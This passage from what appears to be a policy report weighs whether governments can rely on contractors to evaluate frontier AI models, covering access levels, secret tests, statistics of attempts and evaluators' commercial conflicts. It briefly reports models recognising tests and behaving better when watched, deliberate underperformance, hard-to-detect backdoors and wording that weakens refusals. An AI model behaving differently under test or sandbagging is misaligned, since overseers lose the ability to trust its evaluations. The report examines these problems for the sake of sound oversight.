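But privatisation does not explain every failure. After a fire in 1991, six years before it was privatised, BRE recognised that small-scale tests were inadequate for judging external cladding, and the Grenfell Tower Inquiry found no sign that it told the department. The inquiry also accepted that limited money and restrictive contracts had held back the fire investigations, especially after 2012, so the department shared some responsibility for their quality. Information alone also does not make a government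 act. The inquiry devoted a chapter to warnings to government about combustible cladding.

Unlike the department in the cladding case, AISI has technical staff who can question a contractor, and a government can choose between several evaluators of AI models. But BRE had a published test with a fixed pass mark. An evaluator of frontier models often has to invent the test, and officials may find it even harder to notice poor work.

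The case is therefore strong evidence that a government needs its own experts, but weaker evidence that those experts must run every test. The inquiry recommended a new construction regulator and a chief construction adviser with enough staff and money to advise the government. The Construction Index took the recommendation of a regulator to mean that state certification should replace both self-certification and private certification.

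### The case for private testing under public supervision

Unlike proposals for a state laboratory, *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for commercial and nonprofit auditors to check developers' safety claims and examine the whole company as well as its models. One reason Brundage and colleagues give is that society would then not rely "entirely" on governments for technical expertise, capacity and agility.

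An audit can become misleading within days or weeks as a developer changes its model or the surrounding software. The paper therefore calls for automated monitoring, with new reviews after major releases or serious incidents. A government agency with enough staff could do this too, but it might find it harder than a private firm to hire people quickly for a method that hardly existed a year earlier. The paper also suggests that auditors form consortia when no single organisation has all the necessary skills.

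The argument about access is more complicated. Proper audits need confidential material, such as the internal workings of models, training details and records of how the company makes decisions. Companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under strict controls. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI, such as letting a few auditors read certain documents on the company's premises. A developer may well prefer this to opening its files to an agency that can fine it. But the tester a developer prefers may not be the one the public needs, because a state tester with legal powers could demand material that a private auditor can only request.

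Private firms would run the tests, but the public would keep some control through an "auditor of auditors". This nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have to approve its standards. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that already evaluate models, including Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, which gives them a professional interest in this conclusion.

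A better objection to an exclusively public system is that it relies on one institution. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, warn that a body like AISI could become a "single point of failure" if public spending fell. A change of political direction could do similar damage. British ministers changed AISI's purpose without a vote, and if AISI were the only tester, every evaluation in the country would follow the new purpose. The Foundation for American Innovation also worries that the executive won't look for models biased in its own favour, a problem that would be more serious if the executive employed all the testers.

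### Which tests belong inside government

Thurnherr and colleagues avoid a general choice between public and private testing. Their memo, which Robert Trager of Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative co-led, considers who should develop each test and compares four approaches:

- **An AI safety institute develops the test alone.** This is good for secrecy and independence, but it is expensive and doesn't help outside evaluators to grow.
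- **An institute and hired experts develop it together.** The government gains specialised knowledge and can still use classified information, but has to spend time and money on coordination.
- **A government or company funds outsiders to develop it independently.** Several groups can try new methods and repeat each other's work, with less public control over quality.
- **The developer builds the test.** It has the skill and can do the work cheaply, but it has a conflict of interest.

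The memo refers to nine criteria for choosing between them but sets out eight under separate headings. The table applies those eight to two tests. The first is one of the memo's own examples, in which testers with extensive access try to get detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons out of a model. The memo rates that test on expertise, secrecy, access and the scale of harm, and the other entries in the table follow from the memo's definitions. The second test, added for contrast, measures whether a model can fix faults in ordinary software.

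| Criterion | Biological weapons test | General coding test |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | Rare and highly specialised | Common among software engineers |
| Sensitive information | Possibly classified weapons data | Public code |
| Urgency | High if models may soon help attackers and no good test exists | Low, since many tests exist |
| Incentive to prevent harm | Weak for a company, because the harm would fall mostly on the public | Stronger, because customers notice bad code |
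| Access to the model | Extensive | The same as an ordinary user's |
| Cost | High, with experts and secure facilities to pay for | Usually modest |
| Skill in testing methods | High, because testers must defeat safeguards | Moderate |
| Ease of checking the test | Low, because few people may see the material | High, because others can repeat it |
| Suitable developer of the test | A government institute, as the memo concludes | Outside groups, or the AI company if others check the test |

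For tests of whether a model helps people use biological knowledge that is already public, the memo instead recommends paying several outside groups and perhaps requiring AI companies to develop tests that others can verify. Such tests require expertise in biology but no classified data or special access, and a model could help in many uncertain ways. The memo recommends the same approach for tests of hacking skill that don't need access to a model's inner workings. On this reasoning, the Commission was sensible to hire FAR.AI's group to study how much a model helps people, but officials should develop any test based on classified weapons data.

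The memo's criteria can also conflict. They favor having the quickest capable body build a test when harm could come soon and no adequate test exists, but a larger role for government when companies and outside evaluators have the wrong incentives. A severe and immediate danger meets both conditions, and the quickest body may be the AI company itself. The memo gives the criteria no fixed weights, but it suggests asking whether a public body could detect a defective test and how long that would take. An agency can answer that only if it employs people who understand such tests, so the government needs some expertise even when it outsources the work.

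The memo is about developing tests, which is only part of the job. It acknowledges that whoever interprets a result may need to know in detail how the test was built. If a government buys a test but interprets the results itself, as Scale AI proposes, its officials may not know enough about the test to do so.

### Whether a government can build the capacity

AISI is the best evidence that a government can do much of this work itself. It could reach its own conclusions about Mythos Preview, and only a small part of its spending goes to contractors.

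AISI needed money and some time to reach this point. In 2023 its parent ministry turned to Faculty as the only possible supplier. By late 2024 AISI could assign a researcher to discuss Pattern Labs' attacks with the firm every week. The researcher was useful because they could follow the work, and the department supervising BRE lacked that kind of expertise.

Thurnherr and colleagues expect public bodies to have trouble building such teams because governments tend to be cautious with taxpayers' money, bureaucracy slows them down, and private firms often attract the people with specialised skills. But they conclude that a public body can develop expertise over time if it has enough resources, particularly when the public cares about the risk. Other governments may not match AISI's resources. CAISI, for example, has a far smaller budget and would find it much harder to keep specialists for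 every kind of danger.

Employing its own testers doesn't guarantee a government access to the models, since AISI's staff need a developer's permission just as contractors do. The European Commission has the legal power to get access but needs outside help to use it. The American government has tried to avoid building a new institution for its most sensitive work. Executive Order 14409 relies on existing departments and on the National Security Agency, which already has staff with security clearances and hacking experience. This may well be the quickest way to have officials make the judgements instead of contractors, but the process is classified, so the public will have little chance to see whether officials judge any better.

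## Whether an agency can check work it lacks the skill or access to do

Officials who can't tell a sound evaluation from a poor one can still follow a contractor blindly, even if they make every judgement about danger themselves. Derived legitimacy requires an agency that can check the work it pays for. Technical opacity makes this hard with frontier models. Outsiders struggle to check an evaluation because checking takes specialised skill, the developer restricts access to the model, or the tests are secret.

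### Who is able to judge the work

In April 2026 three biologists at SecureBio, with 36 years of laboratory experience between them, spent about 22 hours questioning unreleased versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They concluded that the model usually steered dangerous questions towards safer topics, but that harmless-sounding wording could weaken its refusals. OpenAI had given SecureBio access for this work, so it was not a government evaluation. An agency that bought such a study could check the arithmetic behind the scores, but it would need another virologist to judge whether an answer would really help someone to alter a virus.

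An agency that can't check a contractor's work itself has few outsiders to ask. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on AI evaluation for the British government, said that people with the right expertise will probably have encountered each other during their careers. An agency that wants a second opinion may therefore have to ask the contractor's former colleagues or a firm competing with it for the next contract.

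In the United States, the officials with the skill are often not the ones who decide. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argued that CAISI has the right expertise but lacks money, authority and influence. CAISI played only a peripheral part in the decisions to impose export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in January that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). CAISI has since lost its director, and CyberScoop reported that the head of its parent agency would run it temporarily. If a contractor reports to CAISI but the White House makes the decision, the officials best placed to question the contractor's finding do not decide how it is used.

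Even a skilled reader needs a full account of the test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' published reports with STREAM, a list of details readers need to judge a test of a model's chemical or biological skill. OpenAI's report on its o3 model fully or partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 for any test, and Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 at most 11 of 23. These reports were written for the public, and an agency can require much more detail by contract if its staff know what to ask for.

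### What each level of access allows an evaluator to conclude

To repeat a contractor's test, an agency needs access to the model as well as skilled staff. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that AISI and Apollo Research had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice.

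A government agency has more standing than a small nonprofit, but where access is voluntary it still needs the developer's permission. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. The developer of DeepSeek V4 Pro had published the model's weights, so CAISI could evaluate it in April without such an agreement, and anyone with enough computing power could repeat that evaluation.

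Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, which combine access to the model, information about it and time. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information and time | What an evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Send prompts and read the answers and written reasoning; try earlier checkpoints and versions without safety training; switch off safety filters | System prompt, list of safeguards, the developer's assurances about its own tests; at least 20 business days | The model has the dangerous abilities that the tests found. Finding none gives only basic assurance |
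| AL2, "grey-box" | Train the model further on chosen data; see how likely it considered each word it produced; see how the safety filters respond | Detailed description of the developer's test methods; at least 20 business days | A more reliable estimate of the most the model can do, and of how its safeguards hold up under targeted attack |
| AL3, "white-box" | Inspect and alter the model's internal workings; test the safety filters separately | Full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data; more than 20 business days | The most accurate estimate, with better grounds for ruling out hidden abilities or deliberate underperformance |

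The levels are approximate, and Charnock and colleagues expect to revise them. For example, they say AL1 leaves too little time to design new tests, but it allows the same 20 business days as AL2. More usefully, they point out that one kind of access can't replace another. A backdoor is very hard to find by sending prompts, even for an evaluator who has read everything about how the developer trained the model.

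Limited access restricted what SecureBio could conclude from its week with GPT-5.5. OpenAI switched off its biological content filter, but the model still refused most attempts at many of the tasks in a protein design test, and SecureBio could draw few conclusions from the rest. Even AL1 includes access to a version without safety training, which would probably have shown whether the model could do the tasks.

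In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues believed that no external evaluator had yet tried white-box methods on a closed model. The European Commission has since gained the legal power to demand a model's weights. If only the contractor uses that access, the agency may become less able to check the contractor's work. Officials who have never been allowed to examine a model's internal workings will struggle to judge a finding drawn from them, so an agency should obtain the same access for at least a few of its own staff.

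### Secret tests

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. Notebookcheck reported that because the test may have been in the model's training data, OpenAI built a private version using 20 recently disclosed flaws in a browser component. An agency has the same reason to want private tests, and the European Commission has asked its contractors for them.

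Secrecy towards the public is a separate problem, because an agency that holds the test questions can still have someone other than their author check them. In Europe, this independent check is partly in doubt because SecureBio is to perform quality assurance as well as supply the biological tests. Its partners in FAR.AI's group may review some of this work, but they share the contract.

Comparisons between models and experts need particular care. SecureBio reported that GPT-5.5 outscored every expert who took its 322-question Virology Capabilities Test, but the experts often answered only a subset of questions in their own field. On another of SecureBio's tests, the one expert who beat the model had answered just two questions. SecureBio disclosed all this, but a summary for a minister could easily leave it out. The agency could run a fairly cheap check by giving a sample of questions to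 a few virologists of its own choosing and comparing their answers with the contractor's answer key.

### Effort, refusals and moving targets

An agency cannot easily tell from a score how hard the evaluator tried. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes AISI's results on The Last Ones, the simulated company network. As the token budget grew, the scores of older models such as GPT-4o stopped improving early, while those of the newest models were still rising steeply beyond a million tokens. A contractor that kept last year's token budget would therefore underrate this year's model, yet could truthfully say that it had not changed its method. AISI also varied the number of attempts, running three older models 15 times each with up to 10 million tokens but only five times each with up to 100 million, so comparisons at the larger budget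 rest on less evidence.

Refusals can also distort a score. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90 percent of SecureBio's questions on dangerous human pathogens. The model appears to know little if an evaluator counts refusals as wrong answers, but it outscores GPT-5.5 if the evaluator excludes them. Neither score is a reliable measure of how much Opus 4 knows, since the few questions it answered may have been the easier ones. The choice between the two scores depends on whether the agency wants to know what the model can do or what it will do for an ordinary user.

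Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave better than usual. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a statement quoted by NPR that models are becoming so aware of their situation that researchers are losing the ability to evaluate them in settings where the models believe nobody is watching. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", partly because of OpenAI's findings about this kind of awareness. This weakens reassuring results more than alarming ones, since a model may behave well only because it suspects a test, but one that breaks into a simulated network has still shown that it can. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, which studies the risk of losing control of AI, was less pessimistic and told NPR there was fairly strong evidence that current systems don't pursue very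 long-term goals of their own.

The last difficulty is how quickly models improve. No model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking exercises before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time. Results for a newer version, which completed both of AISI's simulated networks, came about a month after the first Mythos results (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). AISI had already warned that simulated networks without defenders would soon be so easy that results on them would not distinguish the best models.

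Specifying a good test in the contract doesn't solve this problem, because the test may be too easy by the time the contractor delivers it. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, the regular briefings the Commission gets from FAR.AI's group are to cover new ways of drawing out models' abilities. This partly allows for outdated tests, but the Commission then relies on whoever wrote a test to say when it has become obsolete.

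### Reading a small number of attempts

A model that fails all 20 of its attempts at a simulated attack may still be able to carry it out, which an official reading the contractor's report could miss. A model with a 14 percent chance of success on each attempt would fail all 20 in about one such test out of 20, because (1 − 0.14)^20 is about 0.05. With the usual 95 percent confidence, the result therefore rules out only success rates above about 14 percent.

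At that rate, an attacker who could keep trying would have a better than even chance of succeeding within five attempts. The contractor would need about 300 failures in a row to bring the limit down to 1 percent, and that many attempts would be expensive when each uses up to 100 million tokens.

In AISI's April 2026 result, Mythos Preview took over the simulated network in three of ten attempts. The 95 percent confidence interval for its true success rate is wide, roughly 7 to 65 percent, but three successes were enough for AISI to safely conclude that the model was able to take over the network. Even at a 7 percent success rate, a model given ten attempts would succeed at least once about half the time.

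The same figures are much weaker evidence for ranking models. The newer version completed the network in six of ten attempts, twice as many as the older one. But two versions with the same 45 percent success rate would differ by at least three completions in about a quarter of such comparisons. The average number of steps completed is more informative here because it also counts partial progress.

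The calculations deal only with luck. They assume that every attempt had the same chance of success and that no attempt affected another, and they can't correct for a weak set-up. Before an agency relies on 20 failures, it should ask the contractor:

- How many tokens did each attempt get, and was the model still making progress at the limit?
- Did refusals count as failures, and did anyone try a version without safety training?
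- Does the developer intend to release the checkpoint that the contractor tested?
- Did the model write anything to suggest that it had recognised the test?
- Does the total include attempts that crashed or that somebody stopped early?

The agency also has to decide what success rate would worry it. If that rate is 1 percent, 20 attempts are too few to rule it out, which should have been clear before the contract was signed.

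The model succeeded in three of ten attempts, and an official mainly needs to establish what it succeeded at. AISI told it to attack, gave it access to the network and included no defenders. The official would want to know how many real networks are that weak, and whether a likely attacker could pay for the same number of tokens. If the result came from a contractor, the official should also confirm that the contractor made no other attempts.

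### Control over the test and control over the means to run it

Even if a contractor answers all these questions, the agency may still be unable to test the answers. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of authority that such an agency may lack: design authority, which is control over what a test measures and how to score it, and infrastructure authority, which is control over the computing power, data, money and model access that testing requires. Design authority can be partial, for example when an organisation contributes tasks but someone else sets the scoring rules. Their framework is called PAAI, for power, access, adequacy and independence.

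Adan and colleagues applied PAAI to 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. In four of them, outside institutions controlled the infrastructure and most or all of the design, and Africans contributed at most data, translation or tasks. African teams led the design of another five but didn't control the infrastructure. For example, the research community Masakhane designed a test called Uhura, but ran it on commercial models with free credits from OpenAI, which could have withdrawn them. In the other three projects, the teams had design authority and at least some infrastructure of their own.

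No team with design authority alone reached more than partial independence. The two teams that went further, Sunbird AI in Uganda and a group of South African universities, controlled both the design of their tests and the means to run them. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this result is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. Lack of money was not always the obstacle. A Spanish team analysed ultrasound scans from hospitals in five African countries on a single ordinary graphics card, but the hospitals had no part in the analysis.

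To see whether the pattern was limited to Africa, the study also examined three joint exercises held by an international network of government AI institutes in 2024 and 2025. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Canada, a rich country, has no recorded role in running models in any of the three. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud and phishing for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them and provided the scoring instructions. The automatic scoring in that exercise was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the Kenyans who could best spot errors in Kiswahili had little control over it.

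The EU AI Office is the study's example of "execution without design". In the third exercise, its staff ran hacking tests and analysed the records, but the published reports don't credit them with designing any part of the exercise. The evidence for this label is thin because it comes from published documents about a single exercise, in which the office may have agreed to a limited role. The label also doesn't describe how the office supervises its contractors.

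Adan and colleagues leave third-party evaluators in rich countries to a later study. But the distinction applies quite well to a government contract if one asks what the agency controls instead of what the evaluator controls.

| What the agency controls | What it can check | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the design nor the means to run the test | Whether the contractor's report is complete and consistent | Nearly everything else |
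| The design only | Whether the tasks and scoring fit the risk | Whether the contractor ran the test as described |
| The means to run it only | Whether it gets the same score | Whether the test measures the danger at all |
| Both | The design, the running and the score | What the developer says about the model |

In the contract for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, the AI Office has the money and the legal power to demand access to models. The office and FAR.AI's group set the thresholds together, but the group supplies most of the tests and much of the software for running them. So the office could probably repeat a test and get the same score without knowing whether the contractor has interpreted it correctly. To judge that, the office would need a few people who could write such a test themselves, even if they seldom had to, rather than more computing power.

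### Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, lost the ability to check work it had delegated, and the results are unusually well documented. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification on its behalf. Boeing employed and paid the people who checked its designs, so they were much less independent than a contractor hired by an agency. The FAA's loss of understanding is more relevant here than the checkers' lack of independence.

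Boeing equipped its 737 MAX with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the aircraft at too steep an angle. The software relied on one sensor at a time. False readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

Boeing first described MCAS to the FAA as a system that made small adjustments in rare, high-speed conditions. It later extended the software to low speeds and let it move the tail surface about four times as far, but key FAA officials did not learn of this. The FAA also left much of the safety review to Boeing. A regulator decides how closely to examine a system based on what it already knows about it, and most of what the FAA knew about MCAS came from Boeing. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of American and foreign aviation authorities, concluded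 in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate.

In September 2020, after an 18-month investigation, the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published their final report on the Boeing 737 MAX. They blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, concealment by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. For example, Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds if MCAS, a flight-control system, activated by mistake. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and considered the result catastrophic, but Boeing did not give the FAA that result. The staff also found several cases in which Boeing employees working on the FAA's behalf failed to alert the agency to problems.

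Skill alone would not have been enough, because FAA managers sometimes overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, according to the same report. An agency that employs people who can spot a bad evaluation may still ignore them, much as the White House has, in Transformer's view, sidelined CAISI.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but made it easier for the FAA to supervise. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including changes to systems such as MCAS. The FAA must approve each employee who acts for it and provide advisers whom these employees can consult directly. Companies may not interfere with these employees' work. The FAA must review a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates certain decisions on critical design features. The Act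 authorised money to hire more specialists and required a panel of outside experts to review how delegation was working.

That panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reduced but not eliminated managers' opportunities to retaliate against these employees, since the company still influenced their pay.

Most of these measures would suit a contract for AI evaluation. An agency could approve the contractor's key staff, speak to them without their managers present, and require them to report any change in the test or the model. The rule about reviewing assumptions before delegating is harder to copy. Aircraft makers usually add a few new features to a familiar design, so a regulator's experts can focus on those. In frontier model evaluation, almost every assumption is new, and an agency that reviewed them all before hiring anyone would already have done much of the contractor's work.

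## Whether commercial ties bend what evaluators report

If an agency cannot tell a sound evaluation from a poor one, it won't notice when a contractor goes easy on a developer. The contractor may have a motive to do so even under a government contract, where the developer neither chooses the evaluator nor pays for the report. The same developer may hire the evaluator next year, buy shares in it, or decide whether it sees the next model before release. Only a few companies build frontier models, so an evaluator that offends one of them may lose a large part of its market.

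### When leniency pays

An evaluator that cared only about money would gain from leniency when r × V is greater than d × L, where r is the added chance of future work from the developer if the report is lenient, V is the value of that work, d is the chance that somebody detects the leniency, and L is what the evaluator loses if that happens.

In a hypothetical case, a firm is testing a model for a ministry and hopes to win a contract from the model's developer that would bring in £4 million of profit. A lenient report would raise its chance of winning by 10 percentage points, which would add £400,000 to its expected profit. If the ministry found out, the firm would lose £5 million in government work and reputation. The ministry has only a 5 percent chance of finding out, so the expected loss is £250,000, and the firm would gain £150,000 on average by being lenient. If the ministry repeated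 enough of the firm's tests to raise the chance of detection above 8 percent, the expected loss would exceed £400,000 and the firm would do better to report honestly.

The ministry's fee for the report is not part of r × V, because the firm receives it either way. Government money counts only as part of L, and only if the ministry would really drop the firm. DSIT could not easily have threatened to go elsewhere in 2023, when it declared that only Faculty could supply the services it wanted. V may also be something other than money, such as the early access to models that a nonprofit needs to do its work.

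Few evaluators are likely to make this calculation. Kalkar and colleagues point out that bias can unintentionally influence what experts notice and which evidence they pursue. A tester who hopes to work for a developer might stop after three failed attacks when a tester with no such hope would have tried ten. The condition therefore shows where to expect pressure, but not whether anybody gave in to it.

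Commercial pressure can also favour reports of high capability or danger. A developer may want its model to score low on a hacking test but high on a coding test, because coding ability helps sell the product. An agency whose budget depends on AI being dangerous may prefer to rehire an evaluator that finds danger.

### Owners and other clients

CAISI chose Scale AI as an outside evaluator in February 2025. Four months later Meta, which develops its own frontier models, paid about $14.3 billion for a 49 percent nonvoting stake in Scale. Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead AI work at Meta but stayed on Scale's board. Scale told its customers that it remained independent and would keep protecting their data.

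Meta's lack of votes limits its formal control over Scale, but it now has a claim on nearly half of the firm's value. Scale helps the American government test developers' models, so Meta could gain if Scale treated Meta's models gently or its rivals' models harshly. A check for conflicts of interest when CAISI chose Scale would not have found this, so an agency needs to repeat the check whenever an evaluator's ownership changes.

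AISI hired Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, in 2024. According to PublicTechnology, the firm's website already included the line "we enable labs to push the frontier of technology". AISI could therefore see that developers were part of the firm's market. In September 2025 TechCrunch reported that Irregular had raised $80 million in a round led by the venture capital firms Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had both cited its work in evaluations of their models. Sequoia is also an investor in OpenAI. A firm that sells security to developers learns a great deal about how their models fail, which is presumably one reason AISI wanted Irregular, but it also has customers it could lose.

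Faculty has the most complicated ties. It has carried out safety assessments with OpenAI and Anthropic as well as AISI, according to Express Computer's *Accenture to acquire UK-based AI firm Faculty to scale enterprise AI capabilities* (2026). In January 2025, during Faculty's second AISI contract, the Guardian reported that the company was developing AI for military drones. Faculty replied that its models helped defence customers build safer and more robust systems, and that it had rigorous ethical policies. The firm was earning money by helping others use AI while advising one part of the government on its dangers, though defence work gives Faculty no obvious reason to favour a developer.

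Accenture, one of the world's largest consultancies, completed its purchase of Faculty on 16 March 2026. Accenture did not disclose the terms, but MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Accenture To Buy UK AI Group Faculty In Billion Dollar Deal* put the value at about $1 billion. Accenture already had a large commercial relationship with Anthropic. Anthropic (2025) had announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would train on its Claude models and that a dedicated Accenture business group would help clients adopt them. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

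In September 2026 Anthropic chose Accenture to evaluate its models from inside the company. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty leads the work, which includes attacking models, testing safeguards and assessing whether models behave as intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. So within two years of starting its survey of attacks for AISI, Faculty belonged to Accenture, which both helps to sell Anthropic's models and evaluates them.

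Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, is now also Accenture's chief technology officer and a member of its global management committee. Accenture could separate the people who test Claude from the people who sell it, but that separation would not extend to him. When NPR asked Accenture and Anthropic about the double relationship, Anthropic did not respond, and Accenture referred NPR to press releases that did not address the potential conflict.

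Accenture has conflicting commercial interests. TechInformed reported that Accenture had announced a similar commercial partnership with OpenAI eight days before the one with Anthropic. Anthropic is also a competitor. According to Fortune (2026), it competes directly with large consultancies through a venture with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs that has about $1.5 billion of committed capital. An agency that hired Faculty now would therefore find it hard to guess the direction of any bias.

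None of these ties is known to have changed a finding for a government, but such a change would be hard to detect. A lenient test looks much like an honest test of a harmless model, and an outsider would usually need the logs, a second test or an informant to tell them apart.

### People who move between evaluators and developers

Individuals have ties too. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding METR, and Wang moved from Scale to Meta. Among government testers, Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining AISI to lead its research. Developers can generally pay far more than a nonprofit or a ministry, so the prospect of a job at one may give a tester a personal V even if the employer has none.

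METR has disclosed more about such ties than most evaluators. It said in one report that it shares a research centre with staff from AI companies, and that some people directly involved in the evaluation had "close personal relationships with AI company staff", as quoted by NPR.

Kalkar and colleagues worry more about a "monoculture", in which evaluators and developers share the same ideas about which risks matter, than about favours between friends. In a monoculture, an evaluator with no financial interest could overlook the same danger as the developer. However, former employees who left a company in protest can judge it unusually harshly. Excluding everyone who has ever worked for a developer would remove both those who share its views and those who left in protest, including many people who know how the models work.

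### Evaluators that refuse developers' money

METR refuses developers' money and relies on donations, but its independence is still disputed. *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, in The Straits Times, reports that critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, questioned METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replied that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. This answers the concern about the companies' own money, but not about donations from their investors.

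METR acknowledges that its work with unreleased models and its free use of developers' products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with those developers. Refusing payment therefore lowers V in the leniency condition but does not bring it to zero.

METR has nonetheless published an unwelcome finding. In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic did not shut METR out afterwards, and by October it had given METR's staff more access than any other evaluator had. One case cannot show how other developers would react, and Anthropic had publicly called for outside scrutiny, so excluding a critic would have hurt its reputation.

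A later METR report shows how a developer can limit what an evaluator reports without paying it. METR studied about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models roughly twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said METR had been completely free to form its own conclusions. He conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended the redactions by saying the material was commercially sensitive and might help other companies speed up.

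Both reasons may be sound. But Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and had a great deal at stake, and readers had to trust it to decide which details they could see.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The arrangements developers have made since September 2026 show what a government contract improves. An "embedded" evaluator works inside the developer, with access much like an employee's. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems at Anthropic. The six employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

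Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute in public. METR is in the top tier, with employee-like access and publication rights similar to the middle tier's. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can demand narrowly defined redactions.

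SecureBio, which is in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review. SecureBio also works for the European Commission, so it may help the Commission assess Anthropic while Anthropic is deciding whether to expand its access. Nothing suggests that SecureBio would soften a finding as a result, and the Commission's legal power to demand access makes it less dependent on Anthropic's goodwill. But SecureBio would still benefit from a good relationship with Anthropic, even without receiving any money.

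The table compares these arrangements with a government contract and with the White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who selects the evaluator | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty for AISI, 2024 | AISI | AISI | AISI, which receives the results |
| METR at Anthropic | METR, from its own funds | Anthropic | METR, subject to redactions it can dispute publicly |
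| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Accenture has narrower rights than METR |
| OpenAI's agreements, November 2026 | METR takes no payment | OpenAI, which in many cases also approves individual researchers | Apollo can publish, subject to redaction of confidential material |
| Auditor under the White House accord | The company, as Kalkar and colleagues interpret the accord | The company, on the same interpretation | The pledge to use an auditor sets no rule |

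The accord's pledge is the vaguest of these. According to NPR, the companies promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The pledge is voluntary, and each company can decide what "independent" means. Kalkar and colleagues think the accord endorses a system in which companies choose and pay their own evaluators, and fear it will devalue independent verification.

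According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic expects evaluators to hold no shares in the company and to have no financial or operational dependence on it. Paying Accenture directly is hard to reconcile with that standard. Anthropic says that the work is urgent and that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources". It compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. It admits that the comparison is imperfect, and the most important difference is that a bank cannot choose its examiner.

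On the day Anthropic announced the Accenture partnership, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on embedded evaluators. Its minimum conditions, quoted by The Straits Times, are that frontier AI companies should not own, govern or do other significant business with an evaluator, and that no payment should depend on the evaluator's findings. Accenture appears to fail the condition on other business. If CAISI applied the same conditions to its partners, Meta's stake in Scale would be an obvious problem.

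### Pollution audits in Gujarat

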